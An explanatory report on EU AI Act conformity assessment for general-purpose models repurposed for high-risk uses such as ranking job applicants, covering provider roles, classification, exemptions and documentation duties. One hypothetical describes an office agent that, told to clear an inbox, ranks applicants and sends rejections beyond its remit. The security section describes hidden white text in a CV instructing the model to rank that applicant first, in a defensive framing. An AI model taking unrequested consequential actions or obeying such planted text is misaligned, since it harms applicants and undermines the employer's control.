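# Conformity assessment when general-purpose AI models are repurposed for high-risk decisions

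## Background: high-risk uses, general-purpose models and the parties involved

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which the maker of a product shows, before putting it on sale, that it meets the legal requirements for products of its kind. The European Union uses it for toys, medical devices and many other goods. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act) extends it to AI systems that help decide, among other things, who gets a job interview or whom the police treat as likely to reoffend. Many of these systems now run on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, made by another company. Most of the difficulty in applying the procedure to them arises because it was developed for products with one responsible maker and a stated purpose.

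### How EU product law checks a product

The general pattern for conformity assessment comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template for EU product laws. The manufacturer designs the product to meet the requirements, draws up technical documentation that describes the product and shows how it complies, and carries out the assessment or has someone else do it. If the product passes, the manufacturer issues a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

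For many products, the maker does its own check, which EU law calls internal control. No outsider examines these products, even though the CE mark is easy to misread as an official approval. The European Commission's guidance for manufacturers describes the declaration of conformity as the maker's statement of sole responsibility. Where a product presents higher risks, a notified body (an independent organisation that national authorities appoint) must check its safety.

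Under the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance, a manufacturer that subcontracts design or production must still ensure that the assessment takes place. A manufacturer that buys parts has the same duty, so a toy company that buys motors from a supplier assesses the whole toy, including the motor.

A change of purpose can require a product to go through conformity assessment again. The law firm Cooley (2022) summarises the test in the 2022 edition of the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. A changed product counts as new when all three conditions are met: the change alters its performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard has changed or the risk has risen; and someone supplies the product or, under some laws, puts it into service. The product must then carry the new manufacturer's name and address.

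### Why a general-purpose model fits badly

The AI Act adopts this approach and ties it closely to purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which defines conformity assessment as demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Other definitions depend on the intended purpose. A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve that purpose. A "substantial modification", which triggers a new assessment, is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose assessed.

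These definitions are hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which the Act describes as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can integrate into many different systems. The maker of a language model could test how well it ranks CVs, but the same reasoning would require tests for marking exams and examining asylum applications, and every result would depend on instructions and data that a customer adds later. The customer knows the exact purpose but did not choose the training data, and if it rents access to the model, it generally cannot inspect the model's internals.

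The Act separates models from systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes one only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. The high-risk category covers only systems, so the model itself does not undergo a conformity assessment. Its maker has separate duties, including disclosing information to the companies that build on it. The European Commission justifies those duties on the grounds that these companies need to understand the model well enough to integrate it and meet their own obligations.

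A chat assistant is a system because it has an interface, and the Act classes it as a general-purpose AI system because it serves many purposes. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 85*, such a system may be a high-risk system or part of one, and its provider should cooperate closely with the provider of that high-risk system.

The separation produces a chain of parties:

- The model provider develops the general-purpose model and places it on the market.
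- The downstream provider builds an AI system on a model. The Act's definition also covers a company that builds on its own model, but the harder case is the company that builds on someone else's.
- The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Employers, police forces and courts are typical deployers.
- The affected person is the one whom the decision concerns, such as a job applicant or a suspect. The Act applies to affected persons located in the Union, although its long list of definitions has no entry for them.

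These are roles, and a company can hold more than one or move between them under the rules on who becomes a provider.

### The listed uses

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety part of one, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including biometrics and border control. The entries for employment, law enforcement and justice in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* are given below in plain words.

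Employment (point 4):

- recruiting or selecting people, in particular by targeting job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates;
- making decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers.

Law enforcement (point 6), for systems that police and similar authorities use or that others use on their behalf:

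- assessing the risk that a person will become a victim of crime;
- acting as a polygraph or similar tool;
- evaluating how reliable evidence is during an investigation or prosecution;
- assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, where profiling is not the only basis, or assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour;
- profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

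Administration of justice (point 8):

- helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a particular set of facts, or doing similar work in alternative dispute resolution. (A second entry under this point concerns systems for influencing elections and voters.)

The fourth policing entry includes the qualification about profiling because Article 5 of the Act bans predicting crime from profiling or personality traits alone. The justice entry depends on the user as well as the task. As worded, it places a legal research tool under point 8 if the provider offers it to judges, but not if the provider offers it only to law firms.

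In all these uses, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular result, so a person who lost out may struggle to show unfair treatment. Even so, most of these uses have no outside check. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, sets out the codes that define which systems a notified body may assess, and within Annex III they cover only biometric systems. The provider of an ordinary hiring tool assesses its own product.

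### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm has not trained a model. Its software sends each CV and the job description to a large language model through an API, which lets one company's software make requests to another's, and the model returns a score. The firm adds three guardrails. A system prompt, an instruction sent with every request, tells the model to consider only skills and experience. A filter removes the applicant's name before the CV reaches the model. A recruiter reviews the ranking and can change it. An employer buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview.

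The company that developed the model is the model provider, the software firm is the downstream provider, the employer is the deployer, and the applicants are the affected persons. The recruiter works for the employer, so one of the software firm's three guardrails depends on people the firm does not hire or supervise.

There is little doubt that the tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page of worked examples describes a similar system, which scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who can review or override the result. The Commission classes it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary on the Commission's draft classification guidelines, reports more generally that human involvement alone does not change the classification. It counts only as evidence that the system's own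 task is narrow, merely preparatory, or an improvement to work that a person has already finished.

A small change in a tool's purpose can change whether the high-risk rules apply. In the Commission's examples, a tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs falls outside the employment entry because the employer has no control over it. A tool that organises the contents of CVs into a searchable database falls under the entry but is exempt from the high-risk rules because it performs a narrow procedural task. The software firm could build both of these tools, and the ranking tool, on the same model through the same API, changing only the prompt, the surrounding software and what it tells customers the product is for.

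### From the 2021 proposal to the dates now in force

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk and did not provide for general-purpose models. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, attributes their later inclusion to the spread of generative AI during the negotiations. According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The two reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023, held their final votes on 13 March and 21 May 2024, and published the Act on 12 July 2024. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

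The Act's structure still reflects that history. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities. The ranking tool falls under the rules for systems because of its purpose, while the model inside it falls under the rules for models regardless of how it is used. Important duties to share information and cooperate connect the two sets of rules.

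The two sets also start at different times. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives most of these dates, and the last comes from the amended Article 111.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
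| 2 August 2030 | Final date for systems already on the market that are meant for public authorities |

The Annex III duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by sixteen months. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the European Union approved the regulation on 29 June (*Voting result*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

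The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities. Harmonised standards matter because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. According to the European Parliament briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development that month.

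The amended Article 111 also exempts systems on sale before the starting date from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the software firm starts selling its ranking tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it may never have to assess the tool. The European Parliament and Council explain this rule in terms of types and individual units, which suits manufactured goods. It is less clear how the rule applies when the model provider replaces the model behind the API and the software firm changes nothing.

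### What each kind of evidence can show

No company has yet had to complete an Annex III assessment, which limits what can be known about how the procedure will work in practice. The legal texts establish who owes which duty and from when, although they do not clearly settle some points, such as who owes what when a model is replaced. They are also poor evidence of what companies will do.

Controlled experiments can test whether a guardrail works. A researcher can send a model the same CV twice with only the name changed, or give recruiters a deliberately skewed ranking and count how often they correct it. Such experiments can isolate cause and effect, but only for the model, prompt and participants tested. Vendors replace models every few months, so the results may not hold for the product on sale a year later.

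Observing companies shows how they behave outside the laboratory, including what they publish, document and tell customers. For now, researchers have to rely on other laws, or on the model duties already in force, as a stand-in for the Annex III rules. When a required document is missing, an outsider often cannot tell whether the company broke the rule or decided that the rule did not apply to it.

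A judgment shows how one court divided responsibility on one set of facts. Until the Annex III duties apply, courts will be dividing it under other law, such as discrimination or data protection law. A complaint in a pending case is evidence only of what the claimant alleges, though a ruling that lets the claim proceed shows which legal theories a judge is willing to hear. Cases also depend on someone discovering that an AI system played a part in the decision, which a rejected applicant may never do.

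## When a company that repurposes a model becomes responsible for the assessment

The software firm that sells the ranking tool, not the model provider, has to assess the tool, even though the firm has never trained a model. Under the AI Act, a company can become responsible for the assessment by building a new system on a model or by changing the purpose of a finished system.

### Building a system, or changing the purpose of one

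The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The software firm meets this definition on the day it first supplies the ranking tool. No rule is needed to transfer the role to the firm, because the tool is new and had no earlier provider.

A company can be a provider without having any customers, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use (Schnurr, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, 2026). An employer whose IT department builds a ranking tool for the company's own recruiters is therefore both provider and deployer. Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers outside the EU that place systems on the Union market.

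The other route starts with a finished product. Suppose a vendor sells a chat assistant for drafting and research, and its instructions rule out hiring. If a company then uses the assistant to rank applicants, Article 25(1)(c) can make that company the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) restate that distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties may take on a provider's obligations if they modify the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The rule expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, and it applies even if the company makes no technical change to the system.

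Schnurr, writing for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), illustrates this route with a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses its API to turn a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr places the company under Article 25(1)(c).

That product is almost the same as the ranking tool built by the software firm, which is a provider under the ordinary definition. The difference is that Schnurr's company starts from a system rather than a model. Customers may find it hard to tell whether they are renting a model or a system, since a vendor can add its own filters and instructions behind the API. The company that builds the ranker is the provider either way, so the distinction does not matter for the assessment, but it does affect which of the Act's cooperation duties that company can invoke against its supplier.

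### Rebranding and substantial modification

Article 25(1) has two other triggers, and both start from a system that is already high-risk. Under point (a), a company can become a provider by putting its name or trademark on such a system. For example, a recruitment agency could buy the finished ranking tool and sell it under its own brand. The European Commission adds in a footnote that the parties can allocate the obligations differently by contract, so the agency and the software firm could agree that the firm will keep them.

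Under point (b), a company becomes a provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system its vendor has assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, Schnurr considers them likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

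Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might keep using the system only for outside applicants but extend it from entry-level jobs to every vacancy. Or it might adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, which would change who gets interviews without changing the code or the training data. Schnurr does not settle either case.

Whether the retailer becomes a provider depends largely on what the vendor's first assessment covered. If it covered all retail jobs and the full range of settings, the vendor has already foreseen these changes and the retailer remains a deployer, but if it was narrow, even adjusting a setting could make the retailer a provider. Schnurr describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice for vendors because it determines who is responsible for assessment later. Buyers would benefit from checking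 that scope before changing anything.

### Paragraph 12 and general-purpose assistants

Article 25(1)(c) applies only if the original system was not high-risk, so whether it covers a repurposed general assistant depends on how the law classed that assistant beforehand. According to DLA Piper (2026), organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the legal assistant Harvey are automatically high-risk, since users can apply them to almost anything.

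In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission looks at how the provider presents the system in its instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

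A disclaimer does not keep a system from being high-risk if the rest of the provider's material contradicts it. Suppose a provider's terms of service forbid employment decisions, but its website shows a recruiter asking the assistant for the five best candidates. That assistant is high-risk under paragraph 12. To avoid this, the provider would have to remove the demonstration and describe the limit clearly and concretely across all its materials.

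Paragraph 12 therefore also affects which company must do the assessment. If the assistant is high-risk from the start, its vendor is the provider and must assess it. An employer that uses the assistant as sold for hiring is then only a deployer. If the vendor has properly excluded hiring, an employer that uses the assistant for hiring anyway may become the provider under Article 25(1)(c).

If paragraph 12 makes a general assistant high-risk, the rebranding rule in point (a) of Article 25(1) has an odd result. A company that buys the assistant for its staff and puts its own name and logo on it would seem to become a provider, even if nobody there uses it for hiring.

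#### The dispute

Business groups object that the draft leaves legal uncertainty and could bring too many systems, including general-purpose AI, into the high-risk category (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* sets out the argument more fully, though its writer, abeldantas, opposes it. The writer represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and has roughly 180 members, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

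In this account, the large model providers argue that a literal reading would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk. Anyone can use a general-purpose model for any task, so a model would count as high-risk merely because it could do a high-risk task, and the separate category for general-purpose AI would disappear.

abeldantas replies that paragraph 12 contains no such rule. A system becomes high-risk only if the provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely exclude the high-risk uses. A provider can comply for the high-risk uses, treat the whole system as high-risk, or offer a version that excludes those uses. If it believes a use does not belong on the list, it can argue for changing the list, which the Act allows the Commission to do.

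Paragraph 12 supports this reply on the main point, since capability alone is not enough to make a system high-risk. It also covers systems, not models, so a company that supplies only a model does not become the provider of a high-risk system through it. But the business groups are right that the draft sets a demanding default. A vendor that sells an assistant for any office task has a high-risk system even if it never mentions hiring. Almost any listed use that consists of reading and writing text is feasible for a current language model, and most are foreseeable, so in practice the result depends on whether the vendor has excluded them.

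abeldantas argues that companies cannot claim to be unable to restrict how their models are used, because they already train them to refuse instructions for making bombs. But a request about bombs is usually recognisable from its content, while comparing two CVs looks much like comparing two contracts. A filter strict enough to stop recruiters might also stop applicants who want help with their own CVs, a use that the Commission places outside the employment entry.

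Paragraph 12 concerns how the provider describes and promotes the system, and it does not explicitly require a technical block. A vendor could perhaps meet it with little effort, through consistent wording and some restraint in its advertising. It could exclude hiring in every document while knowing that recruiters use the product for it. The duty to assess could then fall on employers, who know less about the system and are less able to test it.

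A court might also question how the Commission uses foreseeability. The Act separates a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. Under paragraph 12, a use's foreseeability helps to show that the provider intended it, unless the provider has excluded it. A recruiter who asks an assistant to rank candidates could therefore be using it as intended or misusing it, depending on what the provider wrote.

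The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow, according to *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help site. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026, or to have published the separate guidelines on Article 25 that it promised in the draft. Those guidelines are meant to explain when each of the three triggers applies.

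### Exemptions under Article 6(3)

A company whose tool falls under a listed use may still avoid the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts a system if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
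- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. In its view, a system that scores or ranks data is unlikely to count as performing a narrow procedural task. A tool that proposes a substantially different result does not qualify as improving a finished decision, because improving means refining. A preparatory tool may supply general information, such as references to the relevant law, but may not recommend an outcome in the particular case.

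Any system that profiles people loses the exemption, even if it meets one of the conditions. As in EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Predicting how well people would do a job is therefore profiling, though sorting them by age or height is not necessarily. The software firm's ranking tool does not qualify for the exemption, both because ranking applicants is not a narrow task and because the tool profiles them.

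The person profiled does not have to be the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from an employer's usual hiring decisions, which could qualify as pattern detection. But the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the exemption does not apply.

The table gives some of the Commission's other employment examples.

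| Tool | Classification in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Decides for itself which qualifications the job needs | High-risk | Can affect applicants' prospects |
| Checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register | Exempt | Only confirms a fact |
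| Turns background checks into a risk score for each applicant | High-risk | Profiles applicants |
| Audits past hiring decisions using anonymised data | Exempt | Detects patterns in completed decisions |
| Polishes promotion reports after managers have finished their evaluations | Exempt | Improves completed human work |
| Allocates shifts using punctuality, ratings and refusals of earlier shifts | High-risk | Evaluates workers and affects their pay |
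| Suggests busy areas to couriers, who can ignore the advice without penalty | Outside the employment entry | Gives optional information |

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. Before the system goes on sale or into use, the provider must document its reasons, including why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the document, order corrections, and impose penalties if they find that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages deployers to check the EU database before they buy. A customer who adds a ranking function to an exempt CV database turns a system that was not high-risk into a high-risk one, and Article 25(1)(c) can apply.

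#### Human reviewers and linked components

The ranking tool is still high-risk even though a recruiter reviews its results. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change what a system is for. Human oversight is also one of the requirements for high-risk systems. In the background-check example, a caseworker formally reviews each file, but in practice the risk score heavily influences who advances.

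A company also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a product into small parts. Suppose the software firm sold its ranking tool as three modules: one extracts skills from CVs, another compares them with the job description, and the third sorts the results. The first might be exempt on its own. But under the draft, systems whose joint output materially influences a decision about a person count as one system, so the exemption for a single part no longer applies. The same is true of agentic systems, in which AI components plan and carry out linked actions, if the components together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A procedural component can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision.

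This settles the classification but not always who is responsible. If an employer buys the three modules from three vendors and connects them, the result is one high-risk system, and any of the four companies might be its provider. The employer seems the best candidate, since it combined the modules and decided what the system would be used for. However, Schnurr considers it unclear how to divide responsibility between the makers of the parts and the company that combines them.

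### When staff use a general assistant for hiring

Schnurr's CV ranker is an easy case because someone built it for hiring. In a harder case, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees, without ever deciding to buy a hiring tool. Its HR staff still screen and rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees systematically.

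Under the European Commission's draft, software that only presents facts, such as an unaltered employment history, may fall outside the employment entry. Software that assesses how well a candidate's experience matches the job falls within it if the result can affect who advances. A table of each candidate's degrees would therefore probably fall outside the entry. Asking the assistant to compare five candidates with the job description and list their weaknesses would probably fall within it, even if the recruiter does the ranking. Summaries are somewhere in between because they leave things out, and a recruiter who reads only the summary will not know what is missing.

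The draft does not settle whether the employer has modified the assistant's intended purpose. That purpose depends on the provider's own materials, and a recruiter typing a prompt does not produce any such materials. A company policy telling HR staff to compare candidates with the assistant looks like a change of purpose, while a single instance by one recruiter looks more like misuse. The Commission's restatement of Article 25(1)(c) does not give a threshold between the two.

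Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching obligations to risk. An employer could then owe a full conformity assessment for software it did not build and cannot inspect. The paper appeared in a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and large companies would benefit from a higher threshold, but the concern is still valid. A high threshold, however, could leave some high-risk uses unassessed. If the vendor had excluded hiring and the employer did not count as a provider, the assistant would help judge applicants without anyone having assessed it for that use.

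### When an agent moves into a listed use

In another of Schnurr's cases, the provider of a general-purpose system adds the ability to plan and use outside tools, so the system can act with much less supervision. A company connects the system to its internal software. The system then contributes to a high-risk purpose, although no one deployed it for that. For instance, a manager might tell an office agent to clear the backlog in a shared inbox. The inbox contains job applications, and the agent sorts the applicants into strong and weak candidates and sends rejections to the weak ones.

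Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to this case because it is written for situations where someone chose to change the system's purpose. The European Commission's rule on linked components does not clearly cover this case either, since it requires the actions to serve an *intended* high-risk purpose.

Paragraph 12 may fill part of the gap. If the vendor advertised the agent as able to handle any office task and did not exclude hiring, the agent was high-risk from the start and the vendor is the provider. If the vendor did exclude hiring, it can point to that exclusion, and the employer can reply that it never asked the agent to rank applicants. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on how to divide responsibility between them. Until the Commission issues it, an employer that wants to avoid the problem could keep such agents away from applications and personnel files.

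### Fine-tuning and the one-third test

Some companies that repurpose a model also fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own data. This raises the separate question of whether the company has become the provider of a new general-purpose *model*, with the duties that apply to models. The European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out its view. They are not legally binding, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement. According to Schnurr, a company may become a model provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

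A common approximation for the number of operations needed to train a language model is:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

For example, a company might train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. A software firm might then fine-tune all the parameters on 50 million tokens of past job applications.

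- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- One-third threshold: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

The fine-tuning uses about one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Because the firm trains the same number of parameters as the original maker, the test depends only on how many tokens each used. The firm trains on 50 million tokens and would need more than 5 trillion to exceed the threshold. If each application came to 1,000 tokens, the firm would be training on 50,000 applications and would need more than 5 billion. System prompts, filters and human review do not count towards the threshold because they involve no training.

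Ordinary fine-tuning for hiring will therefore almost never make a company a model provider. If a company did become one by fine-tuning a model for its own recruiters, it probably could not rely on the exception for purely internal use, which Schnurr traces to Recital 97. That exception requires, among other things, that the model not affect the rights of natural persons, and a hiring model is likely to affect them.

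Compute is also a poor guide to the effect on applicants. Fifty thousand past decisions could be enough to teach a model an employer's old preferences, including discriminatory ones. The Act addresses that risk through the rules for high-risk systems, which have no compute threshold. The software firm in this example has every duty of a provider for the ranking tool, including the conformity assessment, even though it has none of the duties of a model provider.

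## How the assessment is carried out, step by step

The software firm that sells the ranking tool must show that the tool meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Most of the work comes before the formal assessment, in which, for a hiring tool, the firm checks its own file. Article 8 requires the firm to take the tool's intended purpose and the state of the art into account in meeting every requirement.

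### Risk management and the testing of guardrails

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for as long as the tool is in use. The firm identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It estimates how serious they are, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. It adds any risks it discovers after release. For the ranking tool, the risks include lower scores for women, penalties for career breaks and recruiters who accept the ranking without reviewing it.

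The firm can identify most of these risks itself because they arise from hiring. It is harder for it to identify the model's weaknesses. For example, the provider may have found that the model handles Finnish text badly, but the firm will learn this only if it tests Finnish CVs or the provider discloses it.

Article 9 also sets an order for the measures. The firm first removes or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then controls the risks that remain, and finally informs and, where appropriate, trains the deployer. The firm therefore cannot use a warning in the manual in place of a filter it could have built. The Act has no separate legal category for guardrails, so the system prompt and the name filter count as design or control measures, while the recruiter's review counts as human oversight.

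The firm must test these measures before release, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance. It might decide that a detail signalling an applicant's sex may change the score by more than two points in fewer than 1% of CVs. To test this, it sends each CV twice and changes one detail that the name filter leaves in place, such as captaincy of a women's football team. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n pairs would be 0.99ⁿ. The firm needs that chance to be 5% or less:

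0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

If none of the 299 pairs fails, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the pairs are independent and resemble real applications. The firm can run this test without access to the model's internals. But the result covers only one signal, one prompt and one version of the model, and the firm would have to repeat the test for other signals and languages.

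A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, applies a similar standard to guardrails when explaining the new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. It lists prompt design, output controls and "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get round them. The recital does not apply to hiring tools, but it suggests that an untested instruction to "consider only skills" would be weak evidence of compliance.

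### Data governance for a firm that has trained nothing

Article 10 is the hardest requirement to apply to the ranking tool. It covers high-risk systems that use "techniques involving the training of AI models with data". Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. The provider must also examine the data for bias and keep track of where they came from and how they were labelled and cleaned. Under paragraph 6, if a system is developed without such techniques, these rules apply only to its test data.

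The wording can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, the whole of Article 10 applies because the tool contains a trained model. The firm would then be responsible for text that the model provider collected and that the firm has never seen. The standard would also be hard to apply to that text, because nobody selected it to represent job applicants. On the narrow reading, only the firm's own development work counts. The firm wrote prompts and filters but did not train a model, so only its test data must meet the standard.

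The broad reading fits the words of the first paragraph better, since the tool relies on a trained model. The narrow reading gives the firm a duty it can perform, but it would oddly impose the full duty on a firm that trained a small model on its own applications and a lighter one on a firm that rented a far larger model with unknown training data. A cautious firm would ask the model provider for any available information about the training data and put most of its own effort into the test data.

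Good test data for this tool would be CVs from the jobs, countries and languages it will serve, including CVs from people with foreign degrees or long career breaks. The firm should also examine any sample CVs it puts in the prompt, because it chose them and they influence the scores, even though they do not train the model. If the firm fine-tunes the model on past applications, those applications are training data, and Article 10 applies to them on either reading.

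To check for ethnic bias, the firm may need to know applicants' ethnic origin, which is a special category of data under data protection law. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Union's amending regulation adds Article 4a, which extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The employer and the model provider can therefore run such checks where strictly necessary.

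Testing the scores this way can show that the tool ranks one group lower, but usually not why. The firm can change the prompt, the filter or the scoring, or choose another model, but it cannot correct the original training data.

### Accuracy, robustness and security

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) interprets accuracy here as how well a system performs its intended task, which is broader than the statistical measure of the same name. The paper describes four choices a provider has to make: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. Each choice involves a judgment about which errors matter most.

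In a hiring example, 20 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. A tool that rejects everyone is right 98% of the time. A second tool shortlists 60 applicants, including 18 of the suitable ones. It makes 44 errors (42 unsuitable applicants shortlisted and two suitable ones missed), so it is right 95.6% of the time. The second tool is worse by the statistical measure, although it finds 90% of the suitable applicants and the first finds none.

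The firm also has to decide who counts as suitable. If it compares the ranking with recruiters' past choices, it measures agreement with those recruiters, including their prejudices. Later job performance might be a better measure, but it exists only for people the employer hired. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, the firm must list its metrics, justify them and report the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups. It can do this without the model provider's help. The provider's general benchmark scores would be little use, because they do not reflect the firm's prompt or its customers' applicants.

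To test robustness, the firm can submit the same CV several times, or in different file formats, and see whether the score changes. Security is harder to ensure. An applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the model to rank that person first. The firm can strip out invisible text and test known tricks, but it cannot remove the model's tendency to follow such instructions or find out whether someone tampered with the training data. Nannini, Smith and colleagues recommend in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that providers of AI agents restrict access rights outside the generative model. For the ranking tool, this would mean using ordinary software, not the prompt, to stop the model from opening other files or sending emails.

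### Technical documentation, logs and instructions

Article 11 requires the firm to complete its technical documentation before the tool goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the intended purpose, the design choices and the reasons for them, the system's architecture, the oversight measures, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The guardrails belong in this file as part of the design. In practice, the firm would record the text of the system prompt, the filter's rules, the version of each, and the test results that support them.

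Annex IV also requires the firm to describe how it used, integrated or modified pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, which it can do. Where relevant, the firm must also describe the training data, including their origin and how they were selected, but here it can report only what the model provider has disclosed. Whether an authority would accept "the supplier has not disclosed this" probably depends on which reading of Article 10 it adopts.

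Under Article 12, the tool must automatically record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. A useful log would include the prompt version, the model version that the API reports, what the filter removed, the score and any change the recruiter made. If the API reports only a product name, the model provider could update the model without the change appearing in the log. The firm could partly compensate by scoring the same hundred CVs every night and looking for sudden shifts in the scores. Both the firm and the employer must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

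Article 13 requires the instructions for the employer to give the tool's purpose, its accuracy and limits, the circumstances that may create risks, the oversight measures and any changes the firm has planned in advance. They must also help the employer interpret the results. Having the model write a reason for each score is a weak way to meet that duty, because the reason is more output from the same model and is not reliable evidence of what produced the score.

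### Human oversight

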